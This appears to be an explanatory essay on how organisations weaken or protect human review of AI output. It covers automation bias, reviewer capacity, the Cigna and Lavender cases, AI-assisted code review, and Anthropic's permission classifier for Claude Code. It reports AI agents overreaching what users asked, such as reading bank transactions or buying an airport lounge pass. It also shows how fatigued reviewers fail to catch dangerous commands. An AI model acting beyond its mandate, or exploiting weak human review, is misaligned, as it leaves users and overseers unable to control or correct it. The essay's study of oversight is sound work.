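# How organisations weaken or protect human judgement over AI output

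## What separates judgement from approval

Human review of AI output is a workplace control in which a member of staff, the reviewer, must accept, change or reject an AI system's output before it takes effect. The output can be a draft report, a recommendation, a code change, a decision on a claim or a proposed action. An override is a reviewer's decision to reject or change an output. According to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on police use of AI, human review is the most commonly proposed safeguard for AI in high-stakes work.

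The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, reviewed a long series of troubled cases in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It concluded that merely adding a human to a process is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes, and it put much of the blame on how organisations had set up the work.

### Presence and judgement

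A person can approve every decision without judging any of them. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of the roles people play around running AI systems, distinguishes a human "in the loop", whose action is necessary for each decision, from a human "on the loop", who watches the process and can step in without handling every case. Someone who must click "approve" each time, and does so by reflex, is in the loop but oversees nothing. A person on the loop who can monitor the system effectively may offer better protection.

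*LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on language models, draws much the same contrast between ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, and substantive review, in which the reviewer forms their own judgement and could reach a different result from the AI. Data protection regulators draw a similar line. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish authority AEPD, calls for a person with the authority and competence to change the decision.

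The word "could" matters in that definition because agreement alone proves little. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers might have been rubber-stamping, or the tool might usually be right. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn that a high approval rate is as consistent with a strong model as with a ceremonial review. The approval rate is informative only when compared with the system's error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known, non-zero error rate is not reviewing, even if the process document calls it review.

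### The conditions for substantive review

Much recent work on what a reviewer needs builds on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which takes the main purpose of oversight to be lowering risk and derives four conditions from it. The reviewer needs causal power, meaning that they can take some action that would change the outcome. They need epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and choose that action. They need self-control, the ability to decide on the action and carry it through, which a dull enough job can take away. They also need fitting intentions, meaning that they must want to reduce the risk.

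Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. Designers can use this as a quick test of whether a review is effective. If it would be unfair to hold the reviewer responsible for a missed error, because they could not have known or could not have acted, then on this account the review was not effective.

Later frameworks use more managerial terms. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a workshop of academics, companies and regulators, lists competence, time, information and authority. The earlier and later lists overlap heavily.

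| Condition | Sterz and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Kasneci and Kasneci | *Builder, Defender, Breaker* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | no separate condition | time | time | a decision window longer than a competent reviewer needs |
| Information | epistemic access | information | evidence | evidence, its origin and the machine's uncertainty |
| Competence | epistemic access | competence | expertise | ability to do the task unaided |
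| Authority | causal power | authority | authority | not listed |
| A reason to care about the result | fitting intentions | not listed | incentives | not listed |

Reviewers who lack time can only glance at each output. The EDPS notes that social media moderators often have only seconds to assess an item flagged by an automated filter. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) put specialists in psychology and computer science under similar time pressure. They had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which is under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every test anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The researchers ran these workshops to gather design ideas, so the evidence consists of participants' reports and is of little use for judging how many errors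 they caught.

A reviewer who lacks information can judge only whether an output looks reasonable. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Client advisers could override the category, but the way the system presented its results made it hard to tell whether a category suited the person. For text from a language model, *LAAF* says a reviewer should have the evidence, the system's uncertainty, citations to the retrieved documents, and clear criteria for the decision.

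A reviewer's lack of competence is harder to see from outside, since they may have the whole file and plenty of time. The Basque Country has used a scoring tool called EPV-R since 2010 to estimate the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. Judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores. The EDPS found that they sometimes followed the recommendation without evaluating it.

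A job description can give reviewers authority that they cannot use in practice. In the Polish case, some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the reviewer's objections by default. The harm may extend beyond the blocked decision. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on human oversight involving a drone crash, in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. How knowledgeable people feel is a poor measure of how well they perform, but a reviewer who feels unconnected to the result has less reason to look closely.

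Only two of the four lists include a reason to care, yet it was decisive in Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2016 to 2019, the scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and often issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, and in theory had the power and understanding to override them. But many processed notices without proper review, under internal targets that favoured the number of notices over their accuracy.

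These are case histories, and in several of them more than one condition failed at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. The Polish advisers, for example, also had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. The systems also scored, sorted or matched records and did not write prose. Controlled evidence is limited, and *LAAF* describes oversight mechanisms as widely specified but independently evaluated mostly under simulated conditions. Organisations can still check whether the conditions are met. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns several of them into checklist items, including a maximum workload per shift, a task description that explicitly includes overrides, and the power to halt the system without reprisal.

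### Automation bias and complacency

Even under good conditions, reviewers may not pay enough attention to the output of a machine that usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite evidence to the contrary. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows a wrong suggestion, for example by signing an unjustified refusal that the AI drafted. In an error of omission, the reviewer overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning, as when a medical report is missing from the file and the system's summary omits this fact. Complacency is the related habit of checking a machine too little because it has been reliable and other work is pressing.

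Both ideas have roots in research on control rooms and cockpits. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined industrial plants where automatic control had left operators to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Vigilance studies had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers could fill in a compulsory comment box on an approval screen just as inattentively. Designers should not adopt the half-hour figure as a limit on reviewers' shifts, because it comes from watching for rare signals, and reading a stream of varied drafts is a different task.

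Bainbridge thought another irony was more serious. Management installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The operator cannot retrace the machine's decisions in real time and can judge only whether they seem acceptable overall. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* applies the same argument to general-purpose AI. A reviewer who truly verifies an AI system's analysis has to repeat the work the system was meant to save, so an organisation cannot have both the full productivity gain and full oversight.

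This objection is strong where checking takes as much work as doing the task, but the amount of checking needed varies from task to task. Wu and colleagues would let organisations delegate more where a qualified person can easily inspect the output and see a failure. It may take an hour to find the clause that governs a claim, but only a minute to confirm that the clause exists and says what the draft says. There is no similarly quick way to check whether the claimant's account is believable.

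Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the empirical studies and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Automation bias also affects both groups, and it can distort team as well as individual decisions, so requiring a second person to sign off does not guarantee that it will be avoided.

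Later work on AI has found similar results. In a 2023 study that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review also found that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, so an organisation needs more than a reminder to "check carefully". The EDPS still recommends training, citing research in which people who experienced system failures during training showed less of the bias afterwards. The two positions are compatible if training reduces the bias without eliminating it.

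### Why errors in fluent drafts are hard to see

Bainbridge wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". She was concerned about what she called camouflage, where a controller compensates for a developing fault so well that operators see no trend until the process is beyond control.

A mistake in an AI draft can be hard to see because the grammar, tone and layout can be the same whether the conclusion is right or wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. The cues have to be available, and the person has to notice them and interpret them correctly. In a colleague's draft, a muddled paragraph or an awkward hedge often suggests that the writer was out of their depth. A fluent AI draft may contain no such cues, so the reviewer has to go back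 to the file to find the error.

Weakly supported output can also lose its signs of uncertainty as it is polished into a finished document, a process Kasneci and Kasneci call "uncertainty laundering". Citations can mislead in a similar way when a retrieved document lends authority to a conclusion that the cited passage does not support. Readers become more likely to accept a wrong conclusion, because orderly reasons make it read like a right one, and to miss an omitted fact, because the draft shows no gap where it should be.

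Experience with the system may make matters worse. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is justified. A long run of good drafts raises reliance, and serious failures may be too rare to lower it again. Separately, repeated requests to approve wear down attention, an effect known as approval fatigue. Their article is a perspective piece and gives no estimate of how common either effect is, but the mechanism is plausible and fits the older findings on complacency.

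### An illustrative claims office

The insurance office in this example is invented, as are its figures. An AI system drafts a decision on each claim, with reasons, and a reviewer must accept, change or reject the draft before the decision letter goes out. Ten reviewers, each with 360 working minutes a day, together receive 1,200 drafts a day, of which 48 (4%) are wrong. A full check takes 12 minutes. The reviewer opens the file, reads the evidence, reaches a conclusion and compares it with the draft. The 48 wrong drafts are as well written as the rest, and nobody in the office knows which ones they are.

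## Count the time that review needs

Before anyone reads a draft, the claims office can calculate whether its reviewers have enough time to check them all. Its ten reviewers have a total of 3,600 minutes a day for 1,200 drafts, or 3 minutes per draft, but a full check takes 12. The office's review capacity, the number of outputs its staff can check properly in a given time, is therefore 300 drafts a day, a quarter of what arrives. Checking every draft would take 14,400 minutes a day, or 40 reviewers.

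This calculation depends on a review taking 12 minutes, so someone has to measure the actual time. The simplest way is to time competent reviewers, without a quota, on a sample of real files that includes hard ones. The office should use the average rather than the median, because the median would not reflect the capacity used by a few hour-long files. It should also count the time spent correcting the mistakes reviewers find. If correcting a wrong draft takes another 20 minutes, correcting all 48 would take 960 minutes, more than a quarter of the time the ten reviewers have.

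Management's time allowance is a poor substitute for that measurement. In early 2022, dashboards at the US health insurer Cigna listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance, according to a ProPublica article republished by PNHP, an American doctors' group. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her, "We can't do these cases in four minutes."

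### Why a nearly full queue grows so fast

Forty reviewers would still be too few in practice, because they would have no slack. Drafts arrive unevenly and some checks run long, so backlogs build up. Reviewers cannot save idle minutes from when the queue is empty, so they can only clear a backlog in the spare time they have after it forms. A reviewer who is busy 90% of the time has a tenth of the day for that, while one who is busy 99% of the time has a hundredth.

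Queueing theory can be used to estimate how long drafts wait for review. In its simplest model, drafts reach one reviewer at random, and the time per check varies widely around its average. The average wait before a check starts is then the average check time multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that incoming work fills. A claims reviewer who does only full checks can complete 30 a day.

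| Drafts arriving per reviewer per day | Share of time filled | Average wait, in working time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 48 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 28.5 | 95% | 3 hours 48 minutes |
| 29.7 | 99% | 19 hours 48 minutes |

Going from 27 drafts a day to 29.7 adds 10% to the work but makes the wait eleven times as long. If ten reviewers shared one queue, the average wait would be much shorter, at about 8 minutes when they are busy 90% of the time, but it would still be nearly two hours at 99%. Real waits are longer than the model predicts when drafts arrive in batches, such as on a Monday morning, and shorter when all checks take about the same time.

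When work arrives faster than people can do it, the wait keeps growing. If the ten reviewers insisted on full checks of everything, the backlog would grow by 900 drafts a day. After a five-day week it would stand at 4,500, which would take them fifteen working days to check. Claimants are waiting for their letters, so in practice something has to be cut, and the easiest thing to cut is the time spent on each draft. Reviewers who see the queue growing can clear it by skimming, without anyone telling them to.

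An office where ten people skim 1,200 drafts can have much the same backlog and turnaround time as one where 40 people read them. A manager who watches only those two measures will miss the difference, so the manager also needs to track the minutes spent per draft. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines. AI agents can increase the volume of work without anyone deciding to, but the number of reviewers grows only when someone hires more.

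### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system shows how far the number of cases can exceed what reviewers have time to read. The system checks the procedure on a bill against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts that procedure. If they do not match, a company doctor signs off the denial. Cigna adopted the system more than a decade ago, and it is much simpler than a language model, but the doctor is in the same position as any reviewer who must accept or reject a machine's proposed decision.

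In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal records and interviews with former staff, that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors signed in batches, and one of them said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February, according to monthly scorecards Cigna used to track its doctors' speed.

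At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials come to 100 hours of work. At one minute each, they would have taken 5,000 hours. At the four minutes Cigna allowed for advance approvals, they would have taken 20,000 hours, or full-time work for more than 60 doctors over the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

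Former executives said that processing a denial in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the bills, so before PxDx Cigna had often paid claims without careful review. With PxDx, it denied unread claims instead, which moved the cost of a mistake onto the patient. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal, so most of those mistakes would probably go unchallenged.

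Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), its lawyers said that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approved the denial if they agreed with it. The lawyers also said the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate, but did not give another. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

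If the coverage policy has already settled the medical question, confirming a mismatch could be quick. It is harder to tell from the codes whether the policy did settle it. In ProPublica's article, Cigna denied coverage of a $350 vitamin D test to a patient who was himself a physician. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

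Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits. It let three of the six plaintiffs continue to challenge PxDx, but not the other three, because the evidence showed that the system had not handled their claims. The plaintiffs' plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the judge held that Cigna could not read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also held that, on the facts alleged, doctors could not oversee the system at an average of 1.2 seconds a request. A judge at that stage has to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish that the figure is right.

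By August 2026, when the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The plaintiffs were due to ask in October for permission to sue on behalf of a wider class. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### The 20-second approvals reported in Gaza

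Reports from the war in Gaza describe equally brief checks on decisions to bomb people. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call published an investigation into Lavender, a system that six Israeli intelligence officers said the military used to mark people as suspected militants. According to the excerpt in Longreads (2024), one officer normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male. Staff knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. An officer in The Guardian's *The Machine Did It Coldly* described doing dozens of these checks a day and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

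The 20-second figure appears to come from one officer describing their own work. Fortune (2024) noted that the article names none of its sources and said it could not verify their account. If the account is accurate, the shortage of time also limited what the officer could check. Confirming that a target is male catches cases where the system marked a woman by mistake, but not cases where it marked a man with no connection to a militant group.

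The Israeli military, the IDF, rejected the description. It said it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives, and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to carry out "independent examinations" of each target, and its procedures call for a separate assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm.

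These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The officers described what they did, while most of the IDF's statement concerns what its rules require and gives no figure for the time spent on each target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the accounts "at least partially consonant" and asks what vetting follows the machine's initial screening. The Conversation cites an earlier Middle East Eye report in which an Israeli intelligence source said human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". Logs of the time analysts spent on each target would settle much of this dispute.

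### Code review under AI coding tools

Software teams keep such logs, or something close to them. A developer proposes a change as a pull request, a colleague reviews it, and someone merges it into the product, with the tools recording each step. AI coding tools have increased the amount of code submitted for review. Epoch AI, a research institute, studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository and used language models to estimate how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, an estimated 8% of contributor-days included changes that would have taken more than 24 hours in total, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved. Even so, a reviewer may now receive more work from one colleague in a day than anyone could have written in a day without AI.

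The largest recent dataset on what happens as teams use more AI comes from Faros, which sells a platform for measuring engineering work. The *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers two years of records from 22,000 developers on more than 4,000 teams. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters when AI use was lowest with the two when it was highest.

| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
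|---|---|
| Average size of a change, in lines | +51.3% |
| Files edited per change | +59.7% |
| Median wait for the first review | +156.6% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Average time in review | +199.6% |
| Changes merged without any review | +31.3% |

Developers also merged 16.2% more changes each. Multiplying this increase by the growth in the size of changes suggests about 75% more lines to check per developer, though the estimate is rough because it uses averages across teams.

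Faros gives relative changes without starting levels, so a 31.3% rise in unreviewed merges could mean going from 2% of changes to under 3%, or from 40% to over 50%. Time in review is measured in calendar time, so a change left open over a weekend adds two days even if nobody reads it. The measure therefore reflects the queue more than how carefully anyone looked. Faros also reported only measures that correlated statistically significantly with AI use, which leaves out whatever stayed flat, and other things will have changed at these companies over two years. The pattern of longer waits and more work going through unread still matches what the queueing arithmetic predicts.

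Faros concludes that adding reviewers treats a symptom and that the remedy is to improve code as it is written. This is only partly convincing. Smaller and cleaner changes take less time to check, so the size limits Faros recommends would increase review capacity. A lower error rate alone would not, because reviewers still would not know which changes are faulty.

DORA, a research programme at Google, which sells cloud services and AI coding tools, reached a milder conclusion in its *State of AI-Assisted Software Development* (2025). It surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and found that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses, and that sound engineering practice therefore gives some protection. Faros found the same deterioration in well-run organisations as in others, and argues that surveys record how developers feel before the consequences reach them. For waiting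 times and skipped reviews, logs are better evidence than surveys. DORA and Faros disagree mostly about who is protected, since DORA also found that AI adoption went together with less stable software releases.

Other datasets are useful mainly for comparison. LinearB, which sells tools for tracking and automating software work, based its *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) on 8.1 million pull requests. In the slowest 40% of organisations, a change waits more than 16 hours for a reviewer to pick it up and then spends more than 24 hours in review. In the fastest 10%, the wait is less than one hour and the review takes less than three. *What I learned analyzing 800K GitHub pull requests*, by a developer named Ash, covers 802,979 merged pull requests from a public archive. Of those over 1,000 lines, 90% had no review of any kind, up from 83% in 2024. The figure covers all of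 GitHub, including projects with only one developer, so it is weak evidence about companies.

Osmani notes in *Agentic Code Review* that organisations with competing commercial interests keep finding the same thing. This is somewhat reassuring, though firms that sell measurement all benefit from finding something worth measuring. Osmani also wrongly writes that defects per developer rose "from 9% to 54%", an error readers may see elsewhere. Those figures are separate increases from two Faros reports with different samples.

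An organisation does better to look at its own review queue. GitHub's *Add review cycles and time to adoption phases in the usage API* (2026) describes figures that business customers can now retrieve, including the median minutes from opening a change to its first review, split by how far developers have adopted AI. GitHub, which sells the Copilot coding assistant, counts only merged changes, so the figures leave out any change that a reviewer blocked for good. Anyone using them to judge a review step should count the blocked changes separately.

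### What time pressure does to reliance on AI

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues tested whether time pressure makes reviewers more likely to follow wrong AI advice. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. Overall performance improved with the AI, but in 7% of cases participants abandoned a correct estimate of their own for wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, although it seemed to move participants further towards the wrong answer when it did happen.

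In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues had people solve logic puzzles with several kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed how people used the help and which kinds benefited them most. A person's tendency to over-rely on the AI was a key predictor of their behaviour. The researchers reasonably note that following the AI saves time, which is useful when the AI is likely to be right.

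These results probably understate the problem for a claims office. Participants in both studies worked on a short series of tasks and knew that someone was studying their answers. The pathologists also formed an estimate before they saw the AI's, which a reviewer with 3 minutes and a finished draft may never do. Neither experiment included a queue that grows while the reviewer thinks. Some of the effect is also purely practical, because even a sceptical reviewer cannot notice that the medical report contradicts the draft if they have no time to open it.

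### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

Reviewers are limited by more than time, because people miss things more often when those things seldom appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a rough imitation of baggage screening. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer "nothing there".

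Part of this may come from people pressing keys too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff found in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that many misses disappeared when people could take back their last answer, since they had often seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. An undo button on an approval screen is therefore worth having, and it takes little work to add. In later experiments with harder images, however, the higher miss rate for rare targets persisted even when people could correct themselves.

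Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare among the cases they read. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

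These percentages come from visual search, so nobody should apply them to reading a claim file. The mechanism is likely to apply, though, and it would add to the over-reliance that a long run of good drafts already causes. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) also reports this over-reliance among people who operate AI agents.

More accurate AI therefore makes the reviewer's task harder. Suppose the claims system improves until 1% of its drafts are wrong instead of 4%. The office then gets 12 wrong drafts a day instead of 48, and each reviewer gets about one instead of five. Reviewers who fully check randomly chosen drafts would find one error every 20 hours of checking, on average, instead of every 5.

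The improvement is still worth having. Even at the laboratory miss rates, cutting the share of wrong drafts from 10% to 1% would reduce the errors that get past reviewers from about 19 to about 4 a day, out of 1,200 drafts. But reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer, so an office cannot assume that last year's catch rate applies to this year's system. The remaining errors may also be harder to notice, because developers can most easily fix the mistakes that people spot. In that case, the 12-minute check will need to get longer just as managers see less reason to pay for it. An office that cannot hire 30 more reviewers has to decide which drafts get the full check.

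## Choose which outputs a person reviews

The claims office's reviewers have 3,600 minutes a day, enough to take a hurried 3-minute look at all 1,200 drafts or to fully check 300. They could pick the 300 at random or pick those most likely to be wrong, but either way the other 900 go out unread. To compare these options using two more invented figures, suppose the catch rate, the share of wrong drafts that reviewers stop, is 25% for a hurried look and 90% for a full check.

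| Use of the same 3,600 minutes | Wrong drafts among those reviewed | Errors stopped | Errors sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried look at all 1,200 | 48 | 12 | 36 |
| Full check of 300 random drafts | 12 | about 11 | about 37 |
| Full check of the 300 riskiest, if they hold 60% of the errors | about 29 | about 26 | about 22 |

Carefully checking a random selection of drafts does no better than skimming all of them, so any gain depends on how well the office can predict which drafts are likely to contain errors. If the 300 chosen drafts contain a share *s* of the 48 errors, full checks catch 48 × 0.9 × *s*, or about 43*s*. That equals the 12 errors caught by a hurried look at every draft when *s* is 28%, slightly more than the 25% expected in a random selection. If hurried reviewers caught half the errors, the chosen drafts would have to contain 56% of the errors for full checks to do as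 well. An office therefore needs to know its real catch rates, which it can estimate by planting known errors in the queue.

The time spent on corrections narrows the gap a little. If each correction takes 20 minutes, the office that targets risky drafts could check only about 260 a day and would stop about 23 errors. But almost 10% of the risky drafts are wrong, so each reviewer encounters about three errors a day, and people search better when they occasionally find something.

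The office should also weigh how much harm an error would do. A draft with a 2% chance of wrongly refusing €10,000 has an expected loss of €200, while one with a 10% chance of a €500 mistake has an expected loss of €50. Estimating this for every draft is impractical, so organisations usually group outputs into risk tiers by how much harm an error would do, and apply the same level of checking to everything in a tier.

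Some checks should still go to drafts that look safe. In the example, 19 wrong letters a day go out among the 900 unread drafts, and the office would hear about them only from claimants who complain. If the office moved 30 of its 300 daily checks to random drafts from the low-risk pile, it would stop about two fewer errors a day, assuming errors are spread evenly through the risky pile. But over a month of 20 working days, reviewers would read 600 low-risk drafts and should find about 13 wrong ones. If they find 30, the office knows that its way of predicting risk has stopped working.

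### Sorting by harm and by confidence

Coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands for a developer, already sort their actions in this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code, the company's agent, does this. Reading and searching files cannot change anything, so those actions go ahead. Edits inside the project folder, which the developer can inspect and undo later, also go ahead. For shell commands, web requests and changes outside that folder, an AI model called a classifier decides whether to block the action.

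The rule depends largely on whether someone can undo the action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, recommends a similar rule, under which low-risk actions would proceed automatically, risky ones would need approval, and some would be forbidden. It also recommends checkpoints that let developers reverse mistakes, so they don't have to catch every problem beforehand. A claims office could apply the same test. It can correct an underpayment a week later, but a refusal may lead a patient to go without treatment before the office can reverse it.

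An AI system's reported confidence may be a poor guide to which outputs a person should review, because the system can be confident and wrong. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model label 120 software tools by what they do, such as spending money or deleting data, and simulated a user who had forbidden each kind of action in turn. The system failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending low-confidence labels to a person cut this only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. Yan deliberately included many ambiguous tools, so the error rate is higher than an ordinary set would give, but an office that relied on confidence scores to choose what to review would still miss confident errors.

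### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

Many systems ask a person to approve everything, which can cause approval fatigue. The most detailed figures on this come from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which Anthropic published in August to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with its classifier.

Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The 97% figure alone does not show that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make these decisions, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

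According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80, often because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

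Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what was described to them as a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

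The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
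| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the person to the classifier therefore raises the number of commands caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people and the classifier missed commands independently of each other, the testers should have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses. They caught 6, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise.

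The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised the number of prompts that came before the dangerous one. If it did not, people who click quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, and part of the decline would be due to a different mix of testers rather than fatigue.

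The study has other limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it run longer. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. A developer responsible for a live database would probably check more closely, although the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew about the evaluation.

The comparison also leaves out false alarms, which matter because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's earlier engineering post reports that, in tests, an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own staff. But it also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

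Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they did.

None of these limits is likely to account for the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but they leave it unclear how well an attentive expert would do on a familiar system. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

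### Sending the right cases to people who approve them anyway

Yan's main experiment shows that good sorting can still fail at the last step. 113 people with no software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. For another group, a model allowed 8 actions and passed 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. This sorting was close to ideal, yet the group blocked only 53.9% of the overreach. The last group wrote their own rules in advance and blocked about 40%. They mostly chose "ask me", which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

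People did far better here than in Anthropic's study, probably because the prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and overreach made up more than a third of the actions. Some approvals of overreach were also sensible. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counted as overreach because nobody had asked for it.

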